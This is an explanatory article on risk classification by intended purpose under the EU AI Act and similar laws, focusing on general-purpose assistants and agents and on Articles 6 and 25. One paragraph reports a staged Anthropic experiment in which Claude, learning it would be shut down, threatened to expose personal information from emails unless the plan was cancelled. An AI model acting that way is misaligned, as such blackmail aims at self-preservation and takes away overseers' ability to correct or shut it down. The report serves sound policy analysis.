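# General-purpose AI agents and risk classification by intended purpose

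## How AI laws sort systems by intended purpose

Risk classification by intended purpose is a method of regulating artificial intelligence in which the legal duties attached to a system depend on the use its maker intends. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which attaches heavy duties to software for sorting job applications and very few to software for writing recipes. A chat assistant is harder to classify because it has many uses. A restaurant owner might ask one to draft a menu in the morning and to rank thirty applicants for a waiter's job from their CVs in the afternoon. The Act lists ranking job applicants, but not drafting menus, as a high-risk use, so the same assistant seems to belong in two categories. Which category applies depends mostly on what the company behind the assistant has written about it.

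### The four tiers

The Act divides AI systems into four tiers of risk. The top tier consists of nine banned practices, which the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page by the EU's executive, lists in full. They include social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet for faces to put into recognition databases. High-risk systems come next. They are lawful, but most of the Act's obligations fall on them. Below them are systems that talk with people or generate content, whose makers owe transparency, for example by marking synthetic images as synthetic. Whatever remains poses minimal risk, and the Act leaves it nearly alone. (A separate set of rules covers the models underneath these systems and sorts them by capability, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains.)

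A chat assistant that drafts menus has transparency duties and few others. If it also belongs in the high-risk tier, compliance becomes more expensive.

### Whose intention counts

The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. These documents establish the purpose, so nobody has to guess what a designer had in mind, and advertisements count as well as manuals. A sales page promising to find an employer's best candidates would point to a recruitment purpose even if the manual never mentioned hiring.

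A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The restaurant owner is therefore a deployer when using the system for work, but not when using it to plan a birthday dinner at home.

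CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant as an example. Suppose Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, but a customer's employee screens CVs with it anyway. That use is outside Copilot's intended purpose. If ordinary human behaviour makes it predictable, it counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse, the Act's term for use that departs from the intended purpose but can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

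Article 6, which governs entry to the high-risk tier, never mentions reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the rules for the banned tier now do. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and, among other changes, banned systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers a system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider of an image generator therefore cannot escape the ban by stating an innocent purpose in the manual, but lawmakers wrote no equivalent rule for the high-risk tier.

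Two more definitions concern the assistant itself. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products; OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. The restaurant owner's chat assistant is a general-purpose AI system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose AI model. There is some friction in the wording here. The Act defines a general-purpose system by its many purposes, while the definition of intended purpose speaks of "the use", in the singular. (The Commission hedged in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026), where the relevant heading reads "Intended purpose(s)".)

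### Two routes into the high-risk tier

A system can be classified as high-risk because of its connection to a regulated product or because it has a listed use. The European Commission's *Article 6* page contains the text of both rules.

A system must meet two conditions to qualify under the product route in Article 6(1). First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment before sale. The Commission's overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

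The 2026 amendment tied this route more closely to the provider's stated purpose. The Act's original definition of a safety component covered anything that fulfilled a "safety function", but did not explain that phrase. Now a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. According to the amendment's preamble, the provider determines that purpose. Systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation do not qualify. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its intended purpose. The amendment also moved machinery out of the main regime, so AI in machines will face equivalent requirements under the EU's machinery law instead.

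The other route, Article 6(2), is the one that matters for the restaurant owner. It makes a system high-risk if it appears in the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services and benefits, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance
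- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The annex has 25 entries within these areas, and 24 describe systems by what they are "intended" to do. The exception is remote biometric identification, which Article 3 also defines by purpose. Point 4(a), on recruitment, covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. Nearly every chat assistant can rank applicants, but that ability alone does not satisfy the wording of point 4(a).

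AI agents go through the same two routes. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses much the same definition, but the Act does not define the term. On its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category because it considers them already covered by the definitions of AI system and general-purpose AI model. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a new annex, but only as part of a code for classifying the expertise of the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, so the mention does not affect an agent's tier.

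Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. In their opening example, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude chose stock, set prices and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Such an agent acts quite independently and performs unreliably, but it falls under none of the eight headings in Annex III, because they do not cover running a shop.

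### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

Some systems on the Annex III list are not high-risk after all. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available where the provider intends the system for one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task
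- improving the result of something a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment in one of the listed areas

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance or reliability.

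The European Commission's *Employment* page draws fine distinctions when it applies these rules to hiring. A tool that scores candidates and produces a "top 5" is high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that searches CV databases against a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist is also high-risk. A tool that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search is exempt. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, which suggests that even the Commission has trouble keeping the categories separate. Scheduling interviews and checking a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register are also exempt. Helping an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the recruitment entry, since the applicant controls the tool and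 the employer has no part in it.

These distinctions are workable for a specialised product such as interview-scheduling software, which does only the job it is sold to do. But the restaurant owner's assistant can do every job in the preceding paragraph, and it can go from filing CVs to ranking them after one more typed request.

Providers apply these tests to their own systems. A provider that considers an Annex III system exempt does not need an authority's prior approval, but it must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

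### Duties that come before the sale

High-risk duties attach to a system before it reaches its first customer. Safeguards AI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*, written for vendors of recruitment software, lists the requirements in the order of the Act's Articles 9 to 15:

- risk management
- governance of the data behind the system
- technical documentation
- automatic logging
- transparency
- human oversight
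- accuracy and robustness

The provider must then show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III systems, including recruitment software, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Within that annex, only assessments of biometric systems may involve outside assessment bodies.

These requirements, like the classification, depend on intended purpose. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Real-world testing before release means testing for that purpose, and the provider must state the purpose in the instructions for the deployer. A provider that has not settled on a purpose has nothing to measure accuracy against, since an error rate that is acceptable for writing menus may be too high for screening job applicants.

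The intended-purpose test comes from EU product safety law, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) points out. It suits a product with one function, such as a blood pressure monitor, because the manufacturer knows before the sale what buyers will do with it and can test it for that use.

The Act also requires providers to collect experience from the use of their systems after sale, so that they can spot when something needs correcting. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. But the main checks happen early and depend on a forecast of how the system will be used.

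None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk through Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the Parliament's briefing, Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

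For systems already on the market before those dates, the Act will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision does not list a change in how people use a system as a reason for the Act to apply.

### Other laws that sort by use

Other jurisdictions also regulate AI by its use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a category of "high-impact AI" that includes systems for judging or evaluating people where their rights are at stake. Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law* counts employment decisions among these. The Act doesn't classify by use alone, since it also has safety obligations for high-performance AI and transparency rules for generative AI, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety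 rules, first in world*. The Korean government is generally holding off on fines and investigations for at least the first year, according to the US International Trade Administration. Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" systems in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law will start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave that date in *A view from DC*, and gave the same date for California's rules on automated decisions. The new Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers automated technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", such as a decision about a job. Its definition therefore depends on actual use,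 rather than on the provider's intention as in the EU. On that definition alone, the restaurant owner's assistant would come under the law once its ranking materially influenced the choice of waiter, regardless of the purpose its provider had stated.

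## The case that a general-purpose agent has no fixed purpose to classify

Colorado's definition turns on how people use a system, and the EU's high-risk tier turns mostly on what the provider says the system is for. Critics of the EU's method argue that a general-purpose agent has no single purpose for a provider to state. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The provider settles a system's tier before release.
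2. The tier depends on the use that the provider states.
3. Other people, or the agent itself, choose the real uses after release.
4. Harm follows from the real use, whatever the provider stated.
5. So the tier can be wrong from the first day.

For example, a provider might sell a restaurant owner an AI assistant as general help with writing and planning, which puts it in one of the lower risk tiers. If the assistant then ranks thirty applicants for a waiter's job and puts a good one last, that applicant loses the job regardless of how the provider described the product.

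Few dispute that a system must be classified before release, although Article 25 can later make a deployer who changes the system's purpose its provider. It is less clear whether the provider's statement of purpose settles the risk tier. Gardhouse and colleagues call it an open question whether authorities may go beyond that statement and consider how people actually deploy an agent. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a bare disclaimer would carry little weight.

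The claim that others choose the real uses is partly empirical. Users can repurpose an assistant, but the argument is much weaker if they seldom do so for uses listed in Annex III.

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that a system's potential for harm depends on more than whether someone deploys it in a high-stakes setting. They point to lawyers who relied on case law that a chatbot had invented, and to a companion chatbot that encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen of England. If they are right, purpose-based tiers miss some harms even when the provider states the use correctly.

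The conclusion is modest, because any system of tiers will misplace some products and legislators can tolerate some errors. Whether the argument defeats purpose-based classification depends on how often products are placed in the wrong tier and how much harm results.

### Three ways a purpose moves

The simplest way to give a general-purpose agent a new purpose is to ask it for something new, which requires no change to the product. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who used a large language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts and probation officers have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Nobody had trained the model for that, and Annex III lists predictions of reoffending under law enforcement.

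A system's purpose can also change when an organisation connects it to new data or tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that looks up orders, answers questions and issues refunds, and is subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act. The same agent can become high-risk if a company uses its output in credit or insurance decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this kind of change when they write that an agent's risks grow as it gains new "affordances" (things it is able to do), while its legal duties stay the same.

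Finally, an agent may take on a new use while pursuing a broad goal. Suppose the restaurant owner tells an agent to have two waiters in place by Friday and gives it access to the restaurant's email and calendar. To do this, the agent might advertise the job, read the replies, score the applicants, reject most of them and book interviews with the rest. Nannini and colleagues list almost exactly these actions for a purpose-built recruitment agent, which they class as high-risk. The general agent would perform them as intermediate steps towards the owner's broader goal of having the waiters in place.

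This last kind of movement, which agents make possible, is awkward for the law because no person chooses the high-risk use. An owner who types a request to rank CVs has made that choice, and someone at a company that links its customer-service agent to its credit files has approved the connection. But an owner who asks an agent for two waiters by Friday has not asked it to rank candidates, and may never learn that it did if it reports only the two names.

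In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, Faroldi (2026) attributes the difficulty to agents' ability to chain actions in ways that no developer anticipated. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that provides some evidence. The company gave Claude access to emails in a simulated firm and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude read that the firm's leaders planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment shows an agent taking a step that neither its maker nor its user had specified. However, it cannot show how often agents stray into Annex III uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, because Anthropic staged the situation and Annex III does not list blackmail.

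### How lawmakers handled the problem from 2021 to 2024

This difficulty predates agents. The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, ten months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, but the proposal had no rules on general-purpose AI. Boine and Rolnick think the drafters had an earlier generation of software in mind. Scandals about statistical tools such as COMPAS had dominated public debate in the late 2010s, and the Commission had already tied risk to "the sector and the intended use" in a white paper of February 2020.

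The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate under a presidency that rotates every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency circulated a first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added to the definition of intended purpose that "general purpose AI systems shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". According to the accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, selling or using such a system should therefore not "as such" trigger any duties. The duties would fall on whoever used the system, or built it into another one, for a purpose the Act covered. The presidency thus accepted the critics' main claim years before agents were common, and used it to justify exempting the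 makers of general-purpose systems.

After taking over the presidency, France reversed this in May 2022. Its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), defined a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or answering questions. Any such system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, but not those on logging and human oversight. Where the applicable requirements mentioned intended purpose, providers were to read this as "possible use" as a high-risk system. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

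The French text also let a provider escape these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not apply if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider who learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" had to take measures against it. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could easily have written the exclusion into their terms of use, because the list of high-risk uses was short and specific. The good-faith condition would have made that harder for a provider who could see customers using its system to rank applicants.

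BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, objected in 2022 that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The objection was fair on the Act's own terms, because if risk depends on how a system is used, a system without a settled use has no fixed level of risk.

The Czech presidency came next and postponed the decision. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but that the Commission would specify how in a separate implementing act (a form of secondary legislation), after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Boine and Rolnick note that OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council settled on this text.

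The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own version when its members took notice of ChatGPT. They adopted their position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The position put new duties on providers of "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on large and varied data, designed "for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. Under a new Article 28b, providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, govern the training data, document the model for companies building on it and register it in an EU database. They would also have to ensure that the model reached appropriate levels of performance, safety and predictability.

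None of these duties depended on a system's intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick welcomed the change but thought the predictability rule was impossible to meet, because nobody can try every possible input in every context. The Parliament also defined a general-purpose system as one that can be used for applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed", but it used the definition mainly to decide who becomes the provider after a substantial modification.

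The Council of the EU and the Parliament therefore entered the final negotiations with proposals to regulate different things. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose systems, while the Parliament's Article 28b covered foundation models, according to a Council note from late 2023. Governments were still divided days before the talks of 6 December, when France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish presidency's approach to foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

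The final 2024 Act gives general-purpose AI models their own chapter of rules, which apply without an intended purpose, while general-purpose AI systems are classified under Article 6 like any other system, so their risk tier still depends on purpose. The Act drops both the Slovenian clause and the French rule about possible use, and so leaves open whether a chat assistant has no intended purpose, one very broad purpose or hundreds of small ones. Faroldi takes the different treatment of models and systems as an implicit admission by lawmakers that purpose does not suit general-purpose technology.

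### Purpose first, system second

Boine and Rolnick's main objection is that the high-risk requirements assume "the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". They compare AI with geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that engineers lay in the ground for drainage and reinforcement. Geotextiles for roads and dams must meet different European standards, but the manufacturer knows both uses and can make a fabric for each.

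The provider of a general-purpose system has no such list. It does not know during development whether anyone will use the system in a high-risk setting, and it could not comply early anyway, because the requirements vary with the use. For example, the data governance rules require data with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For a recruitment tool, those people are job applicants in a particular country and trade, but the restaurant owner's assistant could be used on anyone. Building a separate version for every use would defeat the point of a general system, and there are too many uses for that to be feasible.

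Boine and Rolnick expected some deployers to ignore the rules, some to keep general-purpose systems out of high-risk work, and some to try to make the systems comply. The last group would need access to the training data and details of the model, and would usually have to fine-tune it (train it further for the specific task). Schools, courts and local authorities seldom have the staff for that.

They were writing about a draft. Models have also become much more capable since 2023, so an untuned model is now more likely to be accurate enough for a given task. The objection about data has weakened less, because a provider still cannot check a system for bias against a group of people it has not identified.

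Gardhouse and colleagues extend the case from general-purpose systems to agents. They read the Act as tacitly assuming that systems "can be meaningfully bounded at deployment", that their risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between people in defined roles. They accept that this might work for conventional software. But an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, all of which can change after release while its stated purpose stays the same. Two of these scholars, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), argue for a general audience in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but "falls short in practice". One of their examples is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but this task has no single correct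 answer, so there is no agreed standard for measuring accuracy.

Faroldi makes the strongest version of this argument. A provider could declare that an agent's purpose is "helping users", but that is too broad to assess for risk, and any statement narrow enough to be useful would misdescribe the product. The maker of a coffee machine can list its few possible misuses, but the maker of a coding agent cannot, because the agent can do nearly anything that a computer can. Faroldi concludes that better testing or more careful drafting will not solve this problem, because it results from the agent's generality.

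As Faroldi concedes, that conclusion holds only for agents that are truly general. A coding agent confined to a sealed test environment, or a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol, works within known limits, and an assessor can estimate how likely it is to break defined rules there. Much of the disagreement is about how many agents on the market resemble these.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue both sides of this question. They call the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", since an agent works out its steps as it goes and its developer cannot foresee them. But in response to the British data protection regulator's warning that an agent's purposes might be too wide, they say that the purpose is strictly bound by the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and by the tools the agent can use. If an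 agent reaches too much personal data, they argue, it is because someone failed to restrict its access.

One way to reconcile the two views is to require a provider to foresee kinds of use, rather than each step, when classifying an agent. Nobody can predict exactly how an agent will fill a waiter's job, but anyone who gives it an inbox full of applications can predict that it will compare applicants. However, the deployer often connects the inbox, and knows things that the provider did not know before release. The point about prompts and tools therefore weakens the claim that agents have no purpose at all, but gives much less support to a risk tier that depends on the provider's description.

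Nannini and colleagues treat the matter as a practical dilemma. Most agents share an architecture, a language model that can call tools, yet an agent that screens CVs must meet the full high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meetings only has to meet transparency requirements. A company selling a platform for building any kind of agent cannot know which of these its customers will make. It can use contracts and technical limits to rule out uses in employment, credit and healthcare, or it can design for the strictest tier it can foresee. Either course would give the platform a purpose that someone could classify. But restricting uses removes some of the generality customers are paying for, and designing for the strictest tier is open to Boine and Rolnick's objection that a provider cannot meet requirements for a use it has not yet identified.

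### Changes in behaviour are a separate problem

Nannini and colleagues also claim that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot lawfully be sold in the EU at all. Behavioural drift is a change in how a system acts, even if its job stays the same. For example, a recruitment agent that remembers past hires may slowly begin to favour similar candidates, though its purpose is still recruitment. This differs from use drift, which is a change in what people use a system for, as when the restaurant owner's assistant moves from menus to CVs with identical software.

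The claim rests on the Act's definition of a substantial modification, an unplanned change after release that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Nannini and colleagues do not count it as a substantial modification when an agent chooses among documented tools or learns from the current conversation, as long as the provider foresaw and tested this. An agent that keeps retraining itself on its users' data may well count as substantially modified. The hardest cases are agents that find new ways to use their tools, or whose memory gradually changes how they work. If the provider cannot detect and characterise such changes, it cannot tell ordinary variation from a departure from what it assessed, or show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight.

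European product law offers little help, because its general test for modified software was written for updates that arrive at a definite moment, while an agent that accumulates memories changes gradually. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current framework.

Still, the bar applies only if an agent's drift is untraceable. The paper proposes that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. A provider who managed this could comply. The paper also dates from April 2026 and describes the bar as current law, but the July amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties. Finally, the claim concerns only agents that are already high-risk. It does not help with an agent that is in a low tier because its provider described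 it as a general assistant, unless drift takes the agent into new uses. That can happen when an agent combines its tools to do work that nobody documented, so that its behaviour and its use change together.

### Does the Act already cover foreseeable misuse?

A defender of the Act can answer that lawmakers anticipated this problem. Under Article 9(2)(b), a provider must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. Nannini and colleagues rely on this duty. They argue that a provider should first ask what deployers will use its agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable, and that the original provider must still assess misuse when a deployer changes the agent's purpose.

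This is sound advice for a cautious company, but it does not answer the argument. Article 9 applies only once a system has been classed as high-risk, so it cannot correct a mistake in the classification. A company that sells CV-ranking software must consider that an employer might also use it to decide whom to dismiss, but a company that sells a general assistant in a lower tier has no duty under Article 9 to consider that employers might use it to rank CVs.

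The definition of misuse is also a problem, because it covers only use that departs from the intended purpose. If the purpose is "helping users", ranking applicants may not depart from it. Under the Slovenian text of 2021, general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so it is hard to see how anyone could have misused one in the legal sense. The definition also refers to human behaviour and to interaction with other systems. An agent that decides on its own to score applicants does not clearly fit either phrase, although a lawyer could argue that every use of a tool is an interaction with another system.

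Foreseeability would answer the argument only if it helped determine a system's risk tier. It now does so for the ban on intimate images, but not under Article 6. The French presidency's "possible use" rule of 2022 would have given foreseeability roughly this role for a general assistant that foreseeably ranks job applicants.

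## The case for putting the duty on whoever changes the purpose

The French rule of 2022 would have made providers answer for high-risk uses they had not excluded. The opposite approach leaves the provider's risk tier unchanged and gives the high-risk duties to whoever uses the product for a high-risk purpose. In the restaurant example, that is the owner, who, unlike the company behind the assistant, knows that thirty people want one waiter's job and that those at the bottom of the ranking will not get an interview.

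### Why context matters

Engineers have long assessed the safety of machines in the setting where people will use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" work on large language models covers dangers that do not depend on any one application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb.

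In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, that upstream work has limits. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a project deadline. The page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page, so a model that refused to write anything a phisher could use would have to refuse to write emails.

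Job applications raise the same difficulty. A request to compare two CVs might come from an employer, or from an applicant who wants to know why a friend keeps getting interviews. The wording could be identical, but only the employer's request falls under recruitment in Annex III. A provider that had to block the employer's request would probably block the applicant's too.

The essay supports moving the duty only up to a point. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to bias, which is a central worry in recruitment. A provider can test before release whether its model scores the same CV lower under a woman's name, without knowing which employers will use it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting. Narayanan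 and Kapoor also argue that developers profit from good uses and so should bear some of the cost of harmful ones, and that companies hosting models should have to monitor and report misuse. Their premise that the model lacks context has also weakened since 2024, because an agent with access to the restaurant's inbox has much of that context.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, makes the legal version of the case in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that the original provider takes no part in a customer's change of purpose and cannot see or control it. If both companies were responsible for the result, regulators and users would not know which of them had to answer for it. BSA wants "single, identifiable and accountable" providers, and says the AI Act already provides for them.

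One of BSA's targets is the Commission's treatment of components. Suppose one company sells a tool that extracts text from CVs, a narrow procedural task that would normally be exempt, and another company builds it into software that ranks applicants. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the component can lose its exemption once it is part of the larger system. BSA objects that the first company would then take on high-risk duties because of a decision it did not make. (The paper also attacks paragraph 12 of the guidelines, on general-purpose systems.)

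BSA's paper is advocacy, since its members would often be the companies relieved of the duty. But Schnurr (2026) also supports the point about visibility in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. Schnurr writes that a provider may find it "difficult, if not impossible" to monitor every use of a general-purpose system it offers to many customers through an API, a connection that lets other software use the system. The paper was written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and universities as well as companies such as Microsoft and Apple.

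### How Article 25 moves the duty

Article 25(1) of the AI Act can turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the text. It applies to anyone who does one of three things:

- **(a)** puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
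- **(b)** makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- **(c)** modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk

A recruitment agency that sells another firm's CV-ranking software under its own brand falls under (a). For (b), Schnurr describes a retailer that buys software assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the software to choose staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If these changes were not foreseen in the original assessment, the retailer has probably become the provider.

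The restaurant owner's case belongs under (c), but (c) fits awkwardly with the definition of intended purpose, which rests on provider documents that the owner cannot rewrite. For (c) to work, a deployer must be able to give a system a new purpose by deciding to use it differently. But use outside the stated purpose can also count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 25 does not specify when misuse becomes a new purpose. An employer that tells all its recruiters to screen CVs with Copilot, against Microsoft's policy, has more plausibly changed its purpose than an employee who screens a few, which is perhaps only misuse.

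Once the duty has moved, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but under Article 25(2) it must cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendment, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), spells out what this includes where relevant:

- making available technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a high-risk provider's duties
- informing the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
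- giving it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

BSA describes whoever makes the change as "solely responsible, as provider". This is right about who holds the role but omits the help the original provider owes.

Article 25(2) exempts the original provider from the duty to cooperate with the new provider if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. Schnurr notes that the form and placement of such a restriction still need clarifying, as does the level of any technical safeguards needed to support it.

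The exception is oddly drafted. It says that "this paragraph" shall not apply, but the same paragraph contains the rule that releases the original provider from its role. On a literal reading, a company that forbade high-risk use would remain a provider of the system after a customer ignored the ban, while a company that forbade nothing would be released. The rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, so it is much more likely that the exception lifts only those duties, as Schnurr reads it.

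Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must set out the information, access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Suppliers that have forbidden high-risk use are not exempt, so a company that avoids the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) may, as Schnurr points out, still have to cooperate under Article 25(4).

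### From a CV-ranking tool to an agent

Schnurr tests these rules on a chat system that its provider has not sold as high-risk. A company licenses it and builds a recruiting tool on top. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons.

The company becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it has given the chat system a purpose listed in Annex III, even though it has changed nothing inside the system. It must carry out the conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and meet the other high-risk duties. The original provider must give the company documentation, warnings about known failures and technical access, unless that provider has ruled out high-risk use.

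The company seems to be the provider here, and might well be one even without Article 25, since it has developed a system and put it into service under its own name. It is less clear how much help it will get from the chat system's provider, which may have built its product on another firm's model, as Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's. Schnurr (2026), in the companion paper *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that such a provider may not have full access to information about the model, which would limit what it can pass on.

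Now suppose the company licenses the chat system as a general assistant for all its employees. The HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but ask the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some have it compare candidates by skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to change the assistant's purpose. If it is, the company owes all the high-risk duties; otherwise it remains an ordinary deployer and nobody owes any of them.

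Judged by the Commission's hiring examples, summarising resembles the exempt filing of CV data, but a table comparing candidates' skills and degrees comes close to high-risk scoring. Schnurr raises the same doubt about whether a use is high-risk when university teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand against those solutions.

Schnurr traces the difficulty to the lack of a baseline for comparing new uses of a general assistant. A high-risk product has been through a conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so a later use can be compared with that purpose, but a general assistant has had no such assessment.

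In the last variant, the chat system's provider adds planning and the use of outside tools, and the company connects the system to its internal software. The resulting agent may contribute to recruitment, although the company has not decided to use it for that and the provider has not stated a new purpose. If neither has modified the purpose, the agent stays in its lower tier and nobody owes high-risk duties, even if it has ranked candidates. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to this situation and leaves open how the provider and the company should share responsibility.

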